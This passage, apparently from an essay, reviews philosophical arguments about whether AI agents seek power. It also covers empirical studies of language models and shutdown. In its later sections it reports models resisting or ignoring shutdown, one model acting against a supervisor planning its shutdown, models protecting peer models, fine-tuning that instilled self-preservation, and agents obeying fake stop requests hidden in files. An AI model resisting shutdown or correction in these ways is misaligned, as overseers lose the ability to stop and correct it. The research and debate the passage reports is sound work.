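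Survival usually counts as power in this sense. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so it has only one lottery available. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from too. Tarsney argues that free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it, and that money or energy may widen the range of available lotteries in every direction. These claims are somewhat idealised, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

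To compare more positions, Tarsney also allows relabelling. If one position's lotteries contain a copy of another's with the outcomes swapped, the agent is at least as likely to choose the first position. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result for reward functions.

But no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney's counterexample works with three outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get an even chance of the other two. In the other, it can give any one outcome a 3/5 chance, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. The expected utilities depend on how easily the agent is pleased:

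| Utilities of the three outcomes | Rule one out | Make one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (easily pleased) | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An easily pleased agent wants the power to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the power to pursue the best. Tarsney's assumptions about ignorance are compatible with nearly all agents being easily pleased, or with nearly all being hard to please. If we assume more specifically that each utility is drawn independently from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, the agent rules out an outcome two times in three.

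Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can be in a better position than that, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. So if a future AI has a good chance of getting near-absolute power, the gaps in the ranking matter much less, unless it would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek power or already expects to do very well without it. If the AI is instead one of many agents, none of which can get near-absolute power, and trying to gain power is risky, the convergence results may be of little use in predicting what it will do.

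### What counts as the same outcome

Gallow and Tarsney both study expected-utility maximisers with unknown goals, and much of their disagreement comes from how they describe outcomes. Tarsney's argument about survival requires a surviving agent to be able to reach the same outcomes as a dead one. This is impossible in a grand-world decision, where outcomes include which acts the agent chose. If Sia resists shutdown and then does nothing, the outcome differs from one in which it accepted shutdown, even if everything else is the same. No lottery is available after both acts, so neither inclusion nor interiority can hold between them. Absolute power is also impossible, because once Sia has resisted, it can't bring about a world in which it accepted.

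Relabelling still works in the prize game. Swapping the first prize with any later one gives a lottery that Sia can reach by waiting, so Tarsney's result implies that Sia is at least as likely to wait as to take the first prize. If ties are set aside, his assumption about reshuffling also gives the same probability of 4/5. The two models largely agree about this case once they describe the outcomes in the same way.

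Tarsney recognises that an agent might care about its own acts. If it might be averse enough to seeking power, no goal guarantees that it will do so. But when we know nothing about the agent, an aversion to seeking power seems no more likely than an attraction to it, so he suspects that seeking power would still be the more likely choice.

Gallow is right that agents can care about what they do, but his model gives this a lot of weight. It draws the value of each outcome independently, so a million paperclips made after disabling an off-switch are no more similar in value to a million made after leaving it alone than to an empty universe. In the example about keeping desires, Sia has a 1/3 chance of changing them only because it can care about the change itself. If it cared only about the prize, it would never prefer to change them, because it could choose either prize without changing them.

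### Modelling ignorance

Some readers of Gallow's draft objected to the assumption that the values of different worlds are independent, because worlds that are alike in most respects should usually have similar values. Gallow responded to doubts about his distribution by asking what should replace it. He had chosen the most natural one he could find, and he thought this was a charitable reading of the instrumental convergence thesis, which its defenders combine with the orthogonality thesis.

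One reader suggested a Gaussian process, a way of drawing random functions that gives similar worlds similar values. If every world still has the same mean, the reflection argument still works, so the odds between any two acts remain even. But the minimum probability for each act no longer holds. Suppose three acts leave Sia with one, two or three tonnes of steel, and the value of a world rises or falls steadily with the amount. Two tonnes is never the best amount, so the probability of that act is zero rather than at least 25 per cent.

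This kind of structure also makes Tarsney's results more relevant. The less an agent cares about how it reached an outcome, the closer survival comes to offering it everything that shutdown does, and more. Tarsney's results are therefore a better guide to agents that care mainly about outcomes, and Gallow's to agents that care just as much about their own conduct.

Others question or defend the thesis without choosing a distribution over goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the leading accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports the conclusions about danger. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies to Gallow that any goal that takes time to achieve gives an agent some incentive to make shutdown less likely, so the argument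 doesn't need a distribution. But Clark concedes that a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

To predict what an agent will do, we still need to know which goals it is likely to have. One reader of Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one training produces.

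## Whether the arguments apply to trained language-model agents

A language-model agent gets its goals, if it has any, from its training and its instructions. The theorems of Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney mostly concern expected-utility maximisers with goals modelled as random draws. How far they apply to a language-model agent depends on what training produces.

### Whether competition produces utility maximisers

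The usual reason for expecting advanced AI to maximise expected utility is that others could exploit an AI that didn't. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. If it starts with an apple and will pay a penny for each swap, after three swaps it has an apple again and three fewer pennies.

A standard theorem says that an agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

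1. Completeness: it can compare any two prospects.
2. Transitivity: its preferences don't run in a circle.
3. Continuity: it will risk a bad outcome for the sake of a better one if the risk is small enough.
4. Independence: its preference between two prospects stays the same if each comes with the same chance of some third prospect.

The argument is that breaking any of these conditions exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, and that developers will remove such weaknesses as they make AI more capable. The philosopher Adam Bales rejects every step of this argument. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) cites Bales's doubts about treating AI systems as maximisers.

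An agent that breaks the continuity condition might pay a penny to avoid any risk of disaster, however tiny. That may be unwise, but it isn't a certain loss, because the agent gets a lower risk in return. Competition doesn't always remove circular preferences either. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce such circles, yet companies survive in ruthless markets. A circle does harm only if somebody knows about it and is able and willing to exploit it, and such a person could often lie to the agent instead. Avoiding every circle by calculating expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world would also take an impossible amount of computation. Bales concludes that competition may push AI systems towards something like expected-utility maximisation, mostly in situations they meet often.

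His last objection is that we would learn very little from the conclusion even if it were true. The fruit trader also maximises expected utility if it values a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so we can't use the theory to predict anything until we know something about what the agent values. The same is true of Gallow's grand-world decisions, because an agent that can care about its own acts could have a reason for any of them.

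Researchers have tried to measure how well utility functions describe language models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: religion, animals, countries and policy. A utility function fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the others on average, and never fewer than 88.9 per cent. But these preferences did not reliably motivate the models when the researchers used them as incentives.

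*Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, and an improved version of A to A itself, it should prefer the improved version to B. The researchers built 100 ladders of graded statements and compared each rung with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose higher rungs more often. They concluded that current models are less coherent than earlier work had suggested, and that a model's coherence depends more on how much it reasons than on its size.

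So a utility function can summarise a model's answers to a fixed list of questions without guiding what the model does elsewhere. This weakens the case for applying Gallow's and Tarsney's calculations directly to language models. But it doesn't remove the worry about power-seeking, since *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* reaches similar conclusions for many agents that don't maximise anything.

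### Learned goals and random draws

Thorstad argues in his paper on power-seeking that even if power is useful for most goals, and agents therefore pursue some of it, this falls well short of catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit," that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

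An agent willing to disempower humanity would have to care far too little about doing so, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything people stand to lose. Thorstad accepts that training will produce imperfect goals, but an agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned without being dangerous. He thinks the best-known examples of badly wrong goals are weak evidence about more capable systems, because many involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

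To show that language models are different, Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what the instruction left unsaid, but poor evidence of how it would act. Thorstad had already picked out the terrible plan and asked for an opinion on it, whereas an agent working on a long task has to notice that a plan is terrible and then give it up. In an experiment that Thorstad describes elsewhere, Claude 4 acted against a fictional supervisor who was planning to shut it down, though it might well have condemned such conduct if asked about it.

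Thorstad's objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem don't depend on GPT-4o. In one of them, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In the version of Turner and colleagues' example with a single point of reward, the point could go in eight places, and shutdown was the best choice for one of them. If Dreamland has ten states, the point could go in seventeen places, and entering Dreamland is best for ten of them.

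If the counting is reliable, we should therefore expect most agents to go to Dreamland, and developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would value all the sheep about equally because they are much alike, but then the number of states no longer matters, and the original argument against shutdown relied on that number too. Counting doesn't account for how similar two outcomes are, which affects how an agent values them.

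Thorstad also argues that we learn little about an agent with learned values by relabelling them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these options describes a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of relabellings that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the paper, makes a similar point about developers, who use judgement when they choose an agent's rewards.

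Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the theorem to trained agents. They assume that an agent learns its own reward function, and they consider every reward function that fits its behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

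Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Any rewards for the states it can reach are compatible with its training. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it receives the reward for a state it can keep revisiting on every visit. So if a patient agent prefers shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those revisitable states makes it prefer to stay on. With n such states, they conclude that n/(n+1) of the compatible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, or 90 per cent if there are nine.

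The result requires that no reward is negative, which matters because Martin and colleagues proved that an agent with only negative rewards chooses death. It also assumes that every compatible reward function is equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar wanted later work to examine this assumption, and Thorstad has since examined it and finds it implausible. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and a language model that has learned what theft is can apply the idea to new cases in much the same way.

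He is right that training shapes behaviour in new situations, but it can make that behaviour worse. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on single answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. The researchers then tested the models in 36 interactive scenarios of up to eight turns, including shutdown and replacement. The self-preserving behaviour carried over, most strongly in models trained on answers rewritten to include reasons for it. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because the model argued clearly for its survival, although it neither refused nor deceived anyone.

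Thorstad makes a related point about Thornley's theorem that an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen while it stays on. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and that an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it ignores such a request. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Experiments can test whether models have learned that much respect for requests.

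### Goals written in words

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents avoid much of the difficulty of giving an AI the right goal. The agents they describe store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in a file. A language model reads the file, makes a plan and chooses what to do. In one simulated town, an agent called Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours for their votes.

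They claim three advantages for language agents. Developers can write a goal in ordinary language, such as "put the red bricks on top of the blue ones", and rely on the model's common sense instead of turning the goal into a mathematical reward. The goal also keeps its meaning in new surroundings, so an agent told to open chests won't start hoarding keys. And people can read the agent's plans and stop it if they find a dangerous one.

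To illustrate the effect, they start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that human-level AI would carry about a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe through loss of control. Carlsmith multiplies four probabilities (0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95). Dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second reduces the risk 200-fold, to about 0.05 per cent. Smaller cuts reduce it only about fivefold, to 1.9 per cent. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the cuts, which they chose for illustration.

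Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that if the underlying model had goals of its own, it would struggle to promote them secretly, because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and any long-term plan would have to be stored in a file that people can read. That described the agents of 2023 fairly well. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks with tools, so a model has plenty of experience acting as an agent. Its instructions are still in words, but a mathematical reward has shaped how it carries them out, so the problem of rewarding the wrong thing returns.

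Written plans can also be misleading. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the suggestion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried, because they thought nobody would give an agent biased prompts, and GPT-4 did not make the same mistake when they tried it. But an agent that reads web pages and other people's messages will encounter plenty of biased text. Their argument still supports giving agents goals in plain language, but their case for large reductions in risk relies on the agent following the plan it writes down.

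### What a shutdown goal would mean for a model

Goldstein and Robinson's proposal requires an AI that has a single goal and can tell when it has achieved that goal. For a language model, shutdown could mean the end of a conversation, the end of a running copy, or the deletion of the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Many copies can run from the same weights at once, so ending one conversation does not affect the other copies.

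As before, the narrowest goal gives a model the least reason to interfere with anything else. A model whose goal is to have its weights deleted would have to deal with every backup, while one whose goal is only to end its present conversation would not. The second model could still act as a tripwire, since its escape would warn the developers about every copy.

Training might not instil either goal. Rewarding a model for pressing a shutdown button strengthens whatever led it to press the button, which could be a plan to shut down or a habit of pressing buttons of that kind. Both earn the same reward in training, but they lead to different behaviour when developers lock the button in a safe, because a model with only the habit has no reason to crack the codes. The developers might then take the unopened safe as a sign that the model can't hack.

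Behaviour in a test doesn't easily separate the two. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which has a small model choose between continuing to run and stopping, cautions that choosing to continue doesn't demonstrate a motive for self-preservation. The same caution applies to choosing to stop. Developers could also write the shutdown goal into the model's instructions, but it would then compete with what the model had learned in training and would hardly be its only goal.

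### Whether models stop when told to

The best-known study of shutdown resistance comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that moving on to the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the study included more than 100,000 trials. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time without an instruction to allow the shutdown. Adding that instruction cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others cut its rate to 2 per cent.

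Thorstad gives four reasons for caution: the task involved no serious harm, it was a single task, most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions might have removed it. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind had tested the last possibility on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, all three complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace them. They also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted then too, so this result favours task persistence as the explanation. But the team did not test Grok 4.

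Defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis can accept all this. The delivery robot had no wish to survive either, and disabled its switch only to deliver a parcel. If a model resists shutdown in order to finish its task, it is treating survival as a means, as the thesis predicts. The DeepMind results count against a lasting survival goal that carries over from one task to another. This difference matters in practice because developers can change a task's instructions much more easily than a goal instilled by training.

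Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, have since tested seven newer models far more widely. They inserted stop requests, in six wordings, at ten points in the records of each of 150 software tasks or sessions, which made 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check whether a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one software benchmark, 3.6 per cent on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with developers.

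The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests in which the models had no way to check a request, and another in which they hid fake requests in files that the models were reading. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Did not stop, could check | Did not stop, could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
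| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests when it couldn't check them and none when it could. That looks more like caution about who was asking than a wish to keep running. On Terminal-Bench 2, doubt about the request was also the reason models gave most often, in 39 per cent of failures. But doubt can't explain every case, because in the sessions with developers, 61 per cent of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

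Many of the other stated reasons concern the task, such as that it came first or was nearly finished. Rates were lowest on all three sets of tasks after a message that the task had been cancelled, which left nothing to finish. This again favours task persistence, although the message didn't explicitly tell the model to shut down. A wish to survive was not among the main categories of reasons. But stated reasons are incomplete evidence, because 52 per cent of failures on the first benchmark came with no reason.

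These rates measure failure to stop, which is broader than resistance. Some models agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which Biyani and colleagues counted as a failure. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command. It might do that because it has reasoned that it must stay on to finish, in which case it is treating survival as a means. But training may instead have made it very likely to carry on with whatever it is doing.

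Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into models protecting other models, a behaviour the researchers call "peer preservation". Task persistence doesn't explain this behaviour. The researchers suggest that models may be copying patterns in human writing, since people often protect those they care about. They also mention a general aversion to harming other agents as a possible explanation.

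Other tests remove the unfinished task. *Existential Indifference* describes one in which a model judges whether new software should replace old, first in the role of the old system and then in the role of the new one. If the model exaggerates the drawbacks of replacement only when it plays the old system, an unfinished task can't be the reason. It could be imitating people, who defend their own jobs in much the same way. But imitation of the original training text may not fully explain the tendency. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback, which suggests that later training can strengthen it.
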